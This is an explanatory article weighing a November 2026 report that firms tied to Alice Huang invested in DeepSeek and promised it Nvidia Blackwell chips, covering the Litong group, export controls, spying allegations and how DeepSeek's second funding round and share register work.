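# The report that firms linked to Alice Huang invested in DeepSeek and promised it Nvidia Blackwell chips

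## What did The Information report on November 12, 2026?

On November 12, 2026, the US technology news site The Information reported that Chinese companies linked to the businesswoman Alice Huang had invested in DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and promised it Nvidia chips. The story was titled *Alice Huang’s Companies Invested in DeepSeek, Promising Nvidia Chips*. The companies belong to the Litong group, a set of firms with ties to Huang and her family, centred on Shanghai Century Litong. They reportedly invested in DeepSeek's second funding round, which raised nearly $16 billion in October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. They reportedly aimed to get closer to DeepSeek and become a supplier of Blackwell chips, a powerful generation of Nvidia hardware that requires a US licence to ship to China.

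The Information attributed its account of the investment to "three people with direct knowledge of the matter". Business reporters use that phrase for sources who took part in a deal or saw its documents, as opposed to people repeating industry talk. The phrase doesn't identify the sources' employers. They could work for DeepSeek, the Litong group or another investor, and their reasons for talking to a reporter would differ accordingly. It also doesn't indicate whether they learned of the deal separately. If all three learned of it at the same meeting, their accounts would be only slightly stronger evidence than one person's.

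The Information has a track record on this subject. It had obtained details of DeepSeek's October round weeks earlier, and a few days before the DeepSeek story it published *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia...*, a long investigation of Alice Huang's dealings. But the claim about the investment comes from The Information alone. Taiwanese outlets repeated it on November 13 without adding new sources.

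### Nvidia, Blackwell and the export rules

Nvidia designs the processors used to train most large AI models. Training means repeatedly running enormous amounts of text through a model, measuring the error in its predictions, and adjusting billions of internal numbers to reduce that error slightly. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split into independent pieces. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which the company first built for video games, can do thousands of these pieces at once. A single chip would still need centuries to train a leading model, so developers wire thousands together, and the speed of the wiring matters almost as much as the speed of the chips. A developer with more or better chips can train a larger model in the same time, or try out more ideas before committing to one. It also needs chips to run the finished model, because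 every answer uses computing power.

Blackwell was until recently Nvidia's most powerful generation of data-centre chips. OpenAI and Anthropic both train their most advanced models on it, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in 張 (2026), *輝達Blackwell晶片流入中國現蹤上海資料中心! 與黃仁勳情婦黃樂難脫關係*. The chips often come built into whole cabinets, so supplying them can mean moving something the size of a very large refrigerator. One such product, the GB300 NVL72, is a two-metre-tall rack that holds 72 Blackwell chips and 36 companion processors and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

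Export controls require sellers to get government permission to send certain goods to certain countries or companies. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on advanced chips. Blackwell chips can legally be shipped to China with a licence, though journalists often call them "banned" there. The difference is small for now, since President Trump has said that he does not currently want these chips to go to China, 張 wrote. Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, includes the H100 and H200, which are weaker than Blackwell but also need a licence. So anyone who promises Blackwell chips to a company in China can't simply buy the chips and send them.

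### DeepSeek and the two Huangs

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in the Chinese city of Hangzhou. The company became famous early in 2025 with models that rivalled some of the best American ones but took far less computing power to develop. That success shook markets and made officials in Washington worry that China could catch up despite the chip restrictions, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who also runs a Chinese AI company, said in an interview on November 26 that DeepSeek's models might trail the American frontier by about 10% while costing 90 to 95% less, according to 中财网's *付费前夜 DeepSeek大佬圈都有谁？* (2026). Lee added that Nvidia's chief executive had once visited DeepSeek to learn from it.

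That chief executive is Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang. Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, is not related to him. She is a Chinese businesswoman and former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large amounts of Nvidia hardware. The Information described her as an "alleged Chinese spy", and the US Justice Department is investigating whether she took part in chip smuggling and intelligence gathering, according to *黃樂遭疑牽線華為與輝達晶片供應鏈 還暗助超微電腦走私產品至中國* (劉, 2026), which draws partly on the American broadcaster CNBC.

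Jensen Huang, who has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, the day the DeepSeek story appeared. The Information's reporters already called him Nvidia's "former CEO", but he returned to the job 11 days later. By November 25, *Firms tied to Alice Huang listed millions in AI hardware in China* (2026), a Reuters story published in Daily Sabah, described him as chief executive again after a "short-lived exit".

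The timing affected how the media covered the DeepSeek story. Both the affair and Nvidia are front-page news in Taiwan, where *搭上老黃發大財？* (2026), from the commercial broadcaster's website 三立新聞網, covered the story under a headline asking whether Alice Huang had got rich by latching on to "Old Huang". The affair has no bearing on whether a company bought shares in DeepSeek.

### Four claims

The story contains four separate claims:

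1. Somebody made an investment in DeepSeek.
2. The firms that made it have links to Alice Huang.
3. The purpose of the investment was to supply DeepSeek with chips.
4. Somebody promised the chips.

They need different kinds of evidence, and it is quite possible for some to be true and others false.

The investment is the easiest claim to check because doing so doesn't require knowing what anyone was thinking. It is also the claim The Information tied most directly to its three sources, which it cited in the same sentence. Chinese companies have to register their shareholders, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) used such records on November 20 to name backers of the second round, including the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. The Information's free summary gives neither the sum nor the name of the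 Litong company that invested, so someone who read only the summary wouldn't know which name to look for.

Whether the investing firms are linked to Alice Huang depends on what counts as a link. The Information wrote of a "network of companies tied to" her, which could include firms she owns now, firms she used to own, and firms owned by a relative or business partner. now財經's *黃仁勳出軌丨黃樂旗下公司據報曾獲對華禁售輝達晶片* reported that she founded one Shanghai company and gave up her shares in 2017 to a new shareholder, whom The Information has identified as her sister. A company like that plausibly belongs to her network, but that would not mean she chose to invest in DeepSeek or even knew about the investment.

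The purpose is harder to establish. Plenty of firms with no chips to offer wanted DeepSeek shares, presumably because they expected the shares to gain value. The Litong group could have wanted only that, or it could have wanted orders from DeepSeek as well. Suppliers sometimes buy a stake in a customer to win its business, which isn't improper in itself. A share register could therefore confirm the investment, but it would be almost no evidence of the motive. That evidence would have to come from people who heard the group explain its reasons, or from documents in which it did.

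The word "promised" could describe anything from a signed contract with quantities and dates to a salesman's informal assurance. It also leaves open how the group would have supplied the chips. The group might have meant to install racks in DeepSeek's own buildings, or to keep the machines and rent out time on them. These arrangements would carry different legal risks, and a group could promise either one without having any Blackwell chips.

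### "Promising" and "meant to"

The article's headline and summary describe slightly different things. The headline has Alice Huang's companies "promising" Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, while the summary gives only the investors' aim, that the investments "were meant to" forge closer ties with DeepSeek. A company may hope to become a supplier without committing to anything. The difference matters here because American investigators would be far more interested in a commitment to deliver controlled chips than in a hope of selling some. The headline also mentions only "Nvidia chips", a category that includes the older Hopper models.

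The same gap appeared in Taiwanese coverage. *傳黃樂投資深度求索 承諾供應輝達晶片* (2026), from the Taiwan edition of the Epoch Times (台灣大紀元), describes Alice Huang herself in its headline as investing and promising chips, while its summary describes several companies linked to her as investing in the hope of supplying advanced Nvidia chips. The headline at 三立新聞網 goes further, describing the chips as Nvidia's "most advanced".

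三立新聞網 makes a more serious error in its summary, reporting that Alice Huang's network has already smuggled $7.5 billion worth of Blackwell chips into China. The figure comes from an earlier investigation by The Information, which found that the network had shipped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. But these were mostly H100s and H200s, about 240,000 chips in all, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI GPU imports*. Someone who had read only the Taiwanese version would think that the group had a huge Blackwell business before it approached DeepSeek and could easily keep its promise. Because the reported shipments were mostly of weaker chips, they don't show whether the group can get Blackwell chips in quantity.

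### No claim of delivery

The Information does not claim in its headline or summary that the Litong group delivered any chips to DeepSeek. The words "promising" and "meant to" refer to the future, and the Taiwanese versions likewise say only that the group promised or hoped to supply chips.

Two other stories are easy to confuse with this one. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was already developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips. If that is right, DeepSeek had found some way to get them before the second funding round, and the Litong group would have been offering more of something DeepSeek already used. On November 27, 2026, The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* carried Bloomberg's findings about Blackwell hardware at a data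 centre in Shanghai. As 張 recounted, two other Chinese companies had listed Blackwell equipment at the site in filings connected with loans. This is evidence that such hardware reached a site linked to Huang, which bears on whether the group could have kept such a promise, but it is not evidence that any was delivered to DeepSeek.

### Replies

DeepSeek, the Litong group, Nvidia and Alice Huang are not known to have replied to the November 12 story. Little can be concluded from this. Yicai Global noted that DeepSeek had still not disclosed details of the second round by November 20, so it would probably have been just as quiet about an investor nobody suspected of wrongdoing.

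Nvidia has responded to related allegations. The December 2025 story described a smuggling scheme in which people installed Blackwell chips in data centres outside China, waited for inspectors to leave, then took the machines apart and shipped them into China. Nvidia called the idea "farfetched" and said it had seen no substantiation and received no tips. Jensen Huang has also argued that such equipment is too big to smuggle, according to 張. These responses concern whether chips cross the border. Even if Nvidia is right about that, the Litong group could still have bought shares in DeepSeek, and could even have promised it chips that the group had no way to get.

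## Who are Alice Huang and the Litong group?

Alice Huang is a Chinese financier, aged about 42, who moved into the AI chip business in 2023. Little about her early career is certain. Fund industry records show that she has worked in banking and investment management, according to CNA's *Alice Huang, Chinese businesswoman tied to Nvidia CEO* (2026). The Straits Times' *Who is Alice Huang, the Chinese exec accused of spying* (2026) reported that a profile on a Chinese fund database also lists jobs at HSBC and as a television reporter, but that the news agency AFP could not verify the profile or find out who wrote it.

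Huang's history is better documented from November 2015, when she joined Shanghai Hexi Investment Management, the private equity firm of Kang Wei, a fund manager whom most accounts describe as her husband. Regulators later penalised both Hexi and Kang over trades made earlier that year. An investor who holds more than 5% of a Chinese listed company has to announce it. *Alice Huang's Rise* (Zhou, 2026) recounts from the regulator's decision that, from January to May 2015, accounts managed by Hexi together held more than 5% of Huiqiu Technology, and at one point 8.3%, but Hexi announced nothing and kept trading. Huang joined only after the trading had ended, according to EconoTimes' *Alice Huang Joined Hexi After Trading Activity Cited in Exchange Reprimand* (2026), so the penalty is not evidence against her.

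She later held 48% of Hexi through another company, and Kang held the other 52%, according to *Alice Huang* (2026), a commentary by Desmond Shum, a businessman who spent more than two decades working in China. Shum wrote that court documents indicate Kang arranged for large blocks of shares to go into her name.

In 2019 a Hong Kong-listed games company, 7Road, agreed to buy a business called Osmanthus from an offshore company that Huang wholly owned, for 1 billion yuan (about $140 million). Shum calls Osmanthus a gaming company, while Scribner (2026), in *What we know about the mystery woman*, calls it a cloud business. Funds associated with Hexi had held the same assets earlier, and Kang was a director of one company in the chain of owners. Yet 7Road reportedly described Huang to its shareholders as an independent third party. A listed company that buys from a connected person usually has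 to disclose more about the deal and may need its shareholders' approval.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed also began as a subsidiary of 7Road. In 2023 the games company sold the Singapore-based subsidiary to Huang Le Ltd, a British Virgin Islands company that bears Alice Huang's Chinese name, according to The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026). The subsidiary was renamed Megaspeed that March, with Alice Huang as managing director and Huang Le Ltd as sole owner. It became a neocloud, a company that mainly rents out AI chips to customers who can't or don't want to own them.

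Nvidia approved Megaspeed as an official partner within four days of the company's creation, and Megaspeed went on to become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The speed of the approval suggests that somebody had prepared for it beforehand. People familiar with Megaspeed told the Financial Times that its largest client was the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Documents that the newspaper reviewed showed that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in 2024, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Chip Pitch Tied to China Scrutiny as Alice Huang Cited Alibaba* (2026). When AFP called the number on Megaspeed's website, the person who answered said it was a residential line and that they were unfamiliar with the company.

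Accounts differ on when Alice Huang stopped running Megaspeed. Scribner wrote that a company called Swiftdata bought Megaspeed in November 2023 and that she resigned as a director soon afterwards. But employees told the Wall Street Journal that she kept leading the business. One employee told Culper Research, which published an investigation of Nvidia's China business in May 2026, that she was "actually still our boss". Megaspeed says she officially left on August 30, 2025, and has no role there now. In mid-November 2026 it repeated that she had not worked there for over a year, Viviani (2026) reported in *Megaspeed*.

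These accounts can all be true, because someone can leave a board and stay on as an executive, or leave an executive job on paper and still give orders. Huang's title at Megaspeed has little bearing on whether the DeepSeek story is right, since the reported investors were Litong group firms, not Megaspeed, and even the latest of the dates is more than a year before DeepSeek's second funding round.

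The August date also falls about two months after Singapore took her passport. The authorities held it from June 2025 to February 2026 while they looked into suspected false declarations involving Megaspeed, then let her go with a stern warning and barred her from returning, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Links Deepen Scrutiny of Alice Huang* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she was living in Beijing by November 12, 2026. One of them said security officials knew she was there, which could mean that they were protecting her, supervising her, or just keeping track of someone in the news. The sources didn't know when or why she had gone to Beijing.

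### Kang Wei

Kang made his name as a stock market analyst. Zhou wrote that he came second in a national ranking of strategists in 2004 and took over a small mutual fund company in his early thirties, and that its assets grew from 1.6 billion to 30 billion yuan in less than a year. He founded Hexi in 2010. *和熙私募往事 Alice Huang与康伟的高光与挫折* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes him as well known in the capital markets, with a wide range of interests, and says Hexi invested repeatedly in technology, media and telecoms.

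The New York Times interviewed 12 people who know Kang, all anonymously, for a profile that The Straits Times also ran as *Scams, lawsuits and data centres* (2026). According to the profile, the data firm WireScreen counted more than 800 companies linked to Kang and his associates between 2020 and 2024. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Husband Built $9 Billion AI Network With China's Help*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, reports that enterprises connected with him proposed more than $9 billion of investments in roughly the same years. They may have spent less, since companies announce many projects that they never finish paying for.

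Kang owns almost nothing on paper. As scrutiny of his businesses grew, he transferred his stakes to other people, and the New York Times identified at least nine apparent proxies. One is Huang Yu, Alice Huang's sister. In 2025 China's securities regulator fined another person among the nine for concealing Kang's control of a company. Holding shares for someone else isn't inherently illegal in China, but it makes ownership records an unreliable guide to who controls a company. In 2017 Alice Huang transferred shares in a Shanghai company, reportedly to a sister. The transfer may have been a family matter, but given the later finding about Kang's proxies, it is at least possible that the shares are really his.

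Two people told the New York Times that Alice Huang brought connections to Chinese officials and to Nvidia, while her husband, Kang Wei, raised the money and came up with the ideas. But Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang's husband, Kang Wei, appeared to accept her affair* (2026) reports that Kang had known Jensen Huang for a decade and introduced her to him, which would mean the Nvidia connection was originally Kang's.

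The two also used that connection to seek investment together. In early 2025 they asked investors to back a data centre project in Southeast Asia worth hundreds of millions of dollars and said that getting Nvidia chips would not be a problem, two of the investors they approached told the Financial Times. They named Alibaba as a client. This pitch was fairly similar to the reported DeepSeek deal, except that the couple offered access to chips to attract investment, while in 2026 the Litong group reportedly invested to win a customer for chips. The earlier pitch makes it more plausible that people in the group would promise chips, but it is much weaker evidence that they could deliver Blackwell chips inside China, because the 2025 project was planned for Southeast Asia.

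Chinese police detained Kang earlier in 2026, three people familiar with the incident told the New York Times. China's foreign ministry referred questions about his whereabouts to an unnamed "relevant authority", and the newspaper could not reach Kang or Alice Huang. If Kang was still in custody when DeepSeek's second funding round closed in October, somebody else must have handled the investment, possibly Alice Huang, a relative or a hired manager.

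### The firms and what connects them

Journalists draw the edges of the Litong group in different places. Reuters looked at companies with links to Huang's family and business associates, according to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026). The Financial Times cast a wider net. It traced a network through hundreds of company filings and more than a dozen sources, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Alice Huang chip network*, recounted. The connections vary a lot in strength:

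| Firm | Business | Connection to Alice Huang | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexi | Private equity | Former executive and 48% shareholder | Ownership and management |
| Megaspeed | Renting out AI chips from Singapore | Founder, owner in 2023, later an executive | Ownership and management; her control after she resigned as a director rests on unnamed employees |
| Century Litong | Leasing AI servers in China | Belongs to the circle of her family and associates | Family and business ties |
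| Century Longteng | Developing data centres | Hexi held 27% from 2021 to 2024 | Ownership, through Hexi |
| Century Huatong | Video games and data centres | Past deals with Hexi's network | Business dealings; its alleged part in an offshore chip plan rests on unnamed sources |
| The Financial Times' shell companies | Buying and moving chips | Part of a wider network around her | Company filings and unnamed sources |

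Century Litong matters most for DeepSeek because it already rents powerful servers to customers in China. It is reportedly an Nvidia "preferred cloud partner", a status Nvidia gives to companies that rent out its hardware. Its parent, Jiangsu Lettall Electronic, is a joint venture, so people outside the Huang family may also have a say in Century Litong's decisions. Reuters linked Century Litong to Alice Huang through relatives and associates, a weaker connection than she had to Megaspeed in 2023, when her own company owned all of it.

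Century Huatong is a large gaming company that turned to investing in data centres. Despite its similar name, it is Century Litong's landlord rather than a sister company. It developed a $6.3 billion complex in Shanghai where Century Litong has rented out servers. Shum includes Century Huatong among the companies that Hexi's network did deals with, but he also says nobody has established that Alice Huang was personally involved in those later investments. Tencent, one of DeepSeek's second-round investors, owns about 10% of Century Huatong. Tencent says that this stake is about games, that it never owned or operated the Shanghai complex, and that it has had no commercial relationship with Megaspeed.

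The Financial Times gives Century Huatong a bigger role. By its account, the story began with Inspur, a Chinese server maker and one of Nvidia's largest partners in the country. In March 2023 the United States put Inspur on the Entity List, which bars sellers from supplying it with controlled US goods without a licence. The listing did not cover an American company that Inspur partly owned, which changed its name to Aivres and kept trading with Nvidia. Nvidia concluded that Aivres met all the export rules. Some of Inspur's Chinese clients still needed chips and turned to Century Huatong. People familiar with the plan told the newspaper that the solution was to present an offshore shell company as a neocloud. A shell company exists legally but does little business of its own, so it can own or buy things without drawing attention to the people behind it.

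The history of Megaspeed fits that description well. It was a games company's Singapore subsidiary that changed owner, name and business in 2023, the same year as the Inspur listing. The filings can confirm those changes but not the motive for them, for which the Financial Times relied on unnamed sources. The newspaper also reported that the companies in the network did not necessarily know the full picture. A firm could therefore have rented space or passed on an order without knowing where the chips would end up. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that Bloomberg's reporting on it contained "misleading information and incorrect insinuations", including about illegal chip transfers.

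### State money and military suppliers

On November 20, 2026, the day before the Financial Times published its investigation, the New York Times reported that $3.6 billion of Chinese state money had gone to firms tied to Alice Huang's family. It also connected companies linked to her family with suppliers of China's military. According to a summary by the Israeli news site ynet, the money passed through companies with links to her relatives or associates, so the family may not have owned them. Huang herself did not receive the $3.6 billion, and the companies it passed through may have kept very little of it.

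An arm of AVIC, a state-backed aviation and defence conglomerate, financed servers and leased them to Century Litong, according to records that Reuters reviewed. The lease connects Century Litong to a defence group, but China's big defence groups also do a great deal of civilian business. Leasing is an ordinary way to pay for expensive machines, and the lender doesn't usually get to use them. Showing that the military benefited would require evidence of who used the computing power.

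The Litong group could plausibly afford to invest in DeepSeek, given its access to that much state funding, and state-backed lenders had evidently been willing to do business with the group.

### The spying allegation

In October 2026 the New York Times reported that the United States had identified Alice Huang as an asset of China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main spy agency. An asset helps an intelligence service without being one of its officers. Her alleged task was to gather information about Jensen Huang and to influence his efforts to get Washington to loosen its limits on chip exports. The allegation comes from US intelligence officials, mostly through unnamed people who spoke to the newspaper.

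The most detailed version appeared on November 22 in The Straits Times' *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), which cites people with knowledge of the intelligence. They said that Alice Huang was in contact with an officer of the ministry from the spring of 2025 until the autumn of 2026, and that Kang had worked with the same agency. American officials later described his contacts as more significant than hers.

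None of the underlying intelligence is public. The sources described electronic surveillance and shipping records. The shipping records reportedly show the couple's role in a network of companies that officials suspect of smuggling chips, so they would help to prove spying only if something else connected that trade to the ministry. The contacts are more direct evidence, but how much they show depends on their content. A businesswoman who dealt in restricted American chips might have had reasons to talk to a security officer besides working for him, or might have found it hard to refuse. Her acquaintance with Jensen Huang goes back to at least 2023, according to The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang*, so the reported dates don't show that the ministry arranged it. But Taiwan reportedly began monitoring her in 2024 on guidance from the US government, so American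 suspicion is older than the contacts described so far.

No prosecutor is known to have charged Alice Huang or Kang with espionage or chip smuggling. On November 12 the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy. This doesn't contradict what the intelligence officials believe, because prosecutors need evidence they can show in court. Reuters could not verify the allegation, according to The Business Times' *Who is Alice Huang, the exec accused of spying on Nvidia's CEO?* (2026). Beijing has repeatedly denied that she worked for the ministry and has called the claim a smear. Neither she nor Kang responded to the New York Times.

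### Shum's rival reading

Shum thinks she is more likely a commercial fixer, someone in Chinese business who earns a living by introducing people who have money to people who control something scarce. He suspects she may also have served as a "white glove", someone who owns or sells things on paper so that the real owner's name stays out of the deal. Tatlow and Feng raised the same possibility in *Explained* and noted that Chinese companies often register in Singapore to obscure where their owners and money come from.

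Shum's best evidence is the sale of Osmanthus. An offshore company in Alice Huang's name stood between a listed buyer and assets that Hexi's funds had held, four years before she had anything to do with AI chips. Megaspeed then looks like the same method applied to a more valuable product. The theory explains her move from finance to computing, the layers of companies and the 2025 pitch to investors without requiring a spy agency. Shum concedes that the corporate records don't show whether she was acting for herself or for Kang and others. The later finding that Kang used proxies, including her sister, makes the white glove idea more credible for the family as a whole. But people told the New York Times that Alice Huang brought the contacts with officials and Nvidia. That describes a partner with real influence, which fits a fixer better than someone who only lent her name.

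Shum's reading does not explain well the reported year and a half of contact with an intelligence officer. He published on November 10, 12 days before that report, so he could not address it. The spying theory explains the contacts easily but adds little to the explanation of the companies, many of which grew out of a business that Kang had been building since 2010. Both theories could be right. A fixer with access to Nvidia's chief executive would be an obvious person for a spy agency to approach, and she could have kept making deals for profit afterward.

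The reported DeepSeek investment fits both explanations. A fixer would want DeepSeek as a customer, and a government that wanted better chips for its leading AI developers would welcome the same deal. But if Shum is right that the group uses white gloves, the shareholder named in DeepSeek's records may not be the person who supplied the money.

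## How did DeepSeek's second funding round work, and do its records show the Litong group?

DeepSeek's second funding round closed in October 2026 and raised about 105.5 billion yuan (nearly $16 billion). None of the 31 partners that invested is a known Litong group firm. But one of them is a fund whose investors include Jiangsu Lettall Electronic, the parent of Century Litong. Lettall put 95 million yuan (about $14 million) into that fund, which appears to have invested nearly everything it raised in DeepSeek.

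### The first round

DeepSeek first took money from outside investors in June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), as Li (2026) reported in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. A large part of it came from the founder. Liang Wenfeng put in about 20 billion yuan himself, next to about 10 billion from Tencent and 5 billion from CATL, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*

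The terms protected Liang's control. Investors had to join a limited partnership that Liang manages instead of buying shares in DeepSeek, and they can't sell for five years, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026). Only the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, invested directly. STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported in July that the fund holds about 0.28%.

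Published estimates of DeepSeek's value after the first round range from about 330 billion yuan to 400 billion, the figure in Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*. A better figure comes from what Kairun, a listed company, disclosed to its shareholders. Kairun invested 40 million yuan through a fund run by Monolith, a Chinese venture capital firm, and ended up with 0.0114% of DeepSeek, according to 东方财富网's *开润股份：子公司间接投资DeepSeek 穿透持股比例为0.0114%* (2026). That implies a value of about 351 billion yuan. The state fund paid about 0.98 billion yuan for its 0.28%, which implies nearly the same value.

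### From 10 billion yuan to 105.5 billion

Talks on the second round began in mid-July. DeepSeek wanted at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation (the company's value before the new investment) of at least 480 billion yuan, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. Later that month, DeepSeek told some prospective investors verbally that the signing was on hold. People familiar with the matter attributed this partly to Liang's frustration over online reports of remarks he had made to investors.

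After a short pause, DeepSeek had resumed the round by early August, with a target of 50 billion yuan and a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion yuan, according to a report in the Chinese business magazine Caijing relayed in *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* (Zhang, 2026). DeepSeek and its investors hoped to keep the round quiet this time. Investors had wanted to put more than 100 billion yuan into the first round, which left plenty of demand unmet, and some of those who missed out were on the list for the second.

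The total kept growing, and by October 6 DeepSeek was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan, with signed term sheets (outline agreements on a deal's main conditions) pointing to nearly 100 billion, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026). Several investors confirmed a total of about 100 billion to the Securities Times, whose story ran on October 23 as 东方财富网's *确认！多家A股公司参与DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资* (2026). A week later The Information reported a final figure of 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors.

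DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through the second round because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive and it wanted protection against an AI bubble, according to a DoNews summary of The Information's story. State-owned investors supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round.

### Partners without votes

On November 19, a week after The Information's story about the Litong group, Chinese reporters found the round in the national company register. A partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan had taken on 31 new partners and become a DeepSeek shareholder, with 17.265% of the company. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) noted that DeepSeek had not confirmed that this was the vehicle for the round. There is little reason to doubt that it was, because the partnership dates from August, its biggest partners are the round's reported leaders, and its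 name differs by one character from that of Hangzhou Chengli, the platform for the first round.

In a limited partnership, limited partners supply the money and can lose no more than they committed, while a general partner runs the partnership, however little it contributed. The general partner here is Hangzhou Chengce, a company in which Liang holds 99%. Chengce's share of the platform's capital fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when the investors arrived, because the platform's registered capital had been only 6,000 yuan, of which Chengce's share was 5,000. Chengce still controls the platform and, through it, the platform's 17.265% stake in DeepSeek.

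Second-round investors therefore have a claim on the profits but no votes, the same arrangement as in the first round, 郑 reported. Liang still holds about 67.42% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly, according to an estimate published by IT之家, a Chinese technology site. No one has publicly reported whether the first round's five-year ban on selling also applies to the second. If it does, second-round investors could not sell until 2031, even though DeepSeek reportedly aims to list on Shanghai's STAR Market in 2027.

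STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026), the fullest account of the round, reported that participants also received few documents about DeepSeek and that those who asked for better terms were mostly told there was no room to negotiate. At least one state-backed investor stayed out because its own rules didn't allow this kind of structure.

A chip supplier could reasonably have hoped that investing in DeepSeek would lead to business with it, although a stake couldn't force DeepSeek to buy anything. DeepSeek reportedly preferred backers whose industries complemented its own, and some internet companies in the round planned to work with it afterwards.

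### The price of 1%

The platform's stake in the register, 17.265%, is very close to what the press reports imply. If DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan at the post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan that Yicai Global reported, the new investors should own about 17.1% (105.5 / 615.5).

The small gap seems to come mostly from the valuation. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.447 million yuan to 19.919 million, so new shares make up 17.43% of the company. Registered capital is a bookkeeping figure used to divide up ownership, and investors usually pay far more for their shares. If 105.5 billion yuan bought 17.43%, the company is worth about 605 billion, almost exactly the August valuation of 500 billion plus the money raised. The widely reported 615.5 billion may be 10 billion too high.

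The platform didn't take all the new shares. The remaining shares, about 0.16% of DeepSeek and worth roughly 1 billion yuan, presumably went to an existing shareholder, since the register shows no other new shareholder.

Tencent reportedly paid about 10 billion yuan for 9.5653% of the platform, so 1% cost about 1.05 billion yuan ($156 million). At that price, the other investors' stakes come to round sums: 8 billion yuan for China Mobile, 7.5 billion for Monolith's fund, 3 billion for the phone maker Vivo, and 1 billion for the carmaker Geely. Investors tend to commit round sums, so the price is probably right.

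A 1% share of the platform represents 1% of 17.265%, or about 0.17%, of DeepSeek. The table's sums and DeepSeek shares are calculated from that price and the registered percentages, except for Lettall's sum, which the company disclosed.

| Investor | Share of the platform | Cost in yuan | Share of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 9.57% | 10 billion | 1.65% |
| CATL, through three funds | 9.57% | 10 billion | 1.65% |
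| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8 billion | 1.32% |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8 billion | 1.32% |
| Monolith's fund | 7.17% | 7.5 billion | 1.24% |
| Lettall, as part of Monolith's fund | 0.09% | 95 million | 0.016% |

### The 31 partners

STAR Market Daily listed every partner. Besides the companies in the table, the industrial investors are:

- China Telecom, Vivo, the appliance maker Midea, Geely, and an affiliate of the electronics manufacturer Luxshare
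- the memory chip designer GigaDevice
- companies tied to the internet businesses Meituan, NetEase, Ctrip and Xiaohongshu

Most of the rest are investment vehicles linked to firms such as Boyu, IDG, Gaorong, Legend Capital, CPE and Loyal Valley, or to the insurer China Life, the investment bank CICC or the chipmaker SMIC.

The percentages add up to 100, so the newspaper didn't leave out any partners. The list doesn't include Century Litong, Megaspeed, Hexi, Century Longteng or Century Huatong. Also missing are Shanghai Yunxi, an investment firm where Alice Huang once worked, and Shenzhen Yifeng, a data centre business that Century Longteng controls. 劉 named both in connection with her. Tencent owns a stake in Century Huatong, but that doesn't make Tencent's DeepSeek stake a Litong group investment.

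The Information could still be right, because more than a dozen of the partners are funds with investors of their own. The register lists only the fund as the partner, so finding a company that invested through one means looking up the fund as well. DeepSeek's rules made such indirect investment more likely. STAR Market Daily reported that some industrial companies, even after winning a place in the round, had to invest through a fund run by an investment firm. The size of the stakes would also have pushed smaller investors toward funds, since the smallest on the list, apart from that of one of CATL's three funds, cost about 500 million yuan.

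### Lettall's 95 million yuan

STAR Market Daily reported that 13 listed companies had invested in Monolith's fund, Tianjin Lisi Xingshen. They included the video site Bilibili, the drinks chain Mixue and 利通电子 ("Litong Electronics"), which is the Chinese name of Lettall. The same two characters, 利通, appear in Century Litong's name, as in the headline of DIGITIMES's *黃樂涉75億美元NVIDIA晶片交易 上海世紀利通扮關鍵角色* (2026). English speakers would easily miss this match because one company spells the name "Lettall" and the other "Litong".

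Ownership also connects the two companies. Lettall is a listed manufacturer of parts for liquid crystal displays. In June 2023 it announced that it would pay 450 million yuan for 90% of Century Litong, then one day old, to start renting out computing power for AI, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Lettall Hits 2 1/2-Year High on Plan to Take Majority Stake*. Lettall's shares rose by the daily limit of 10%.

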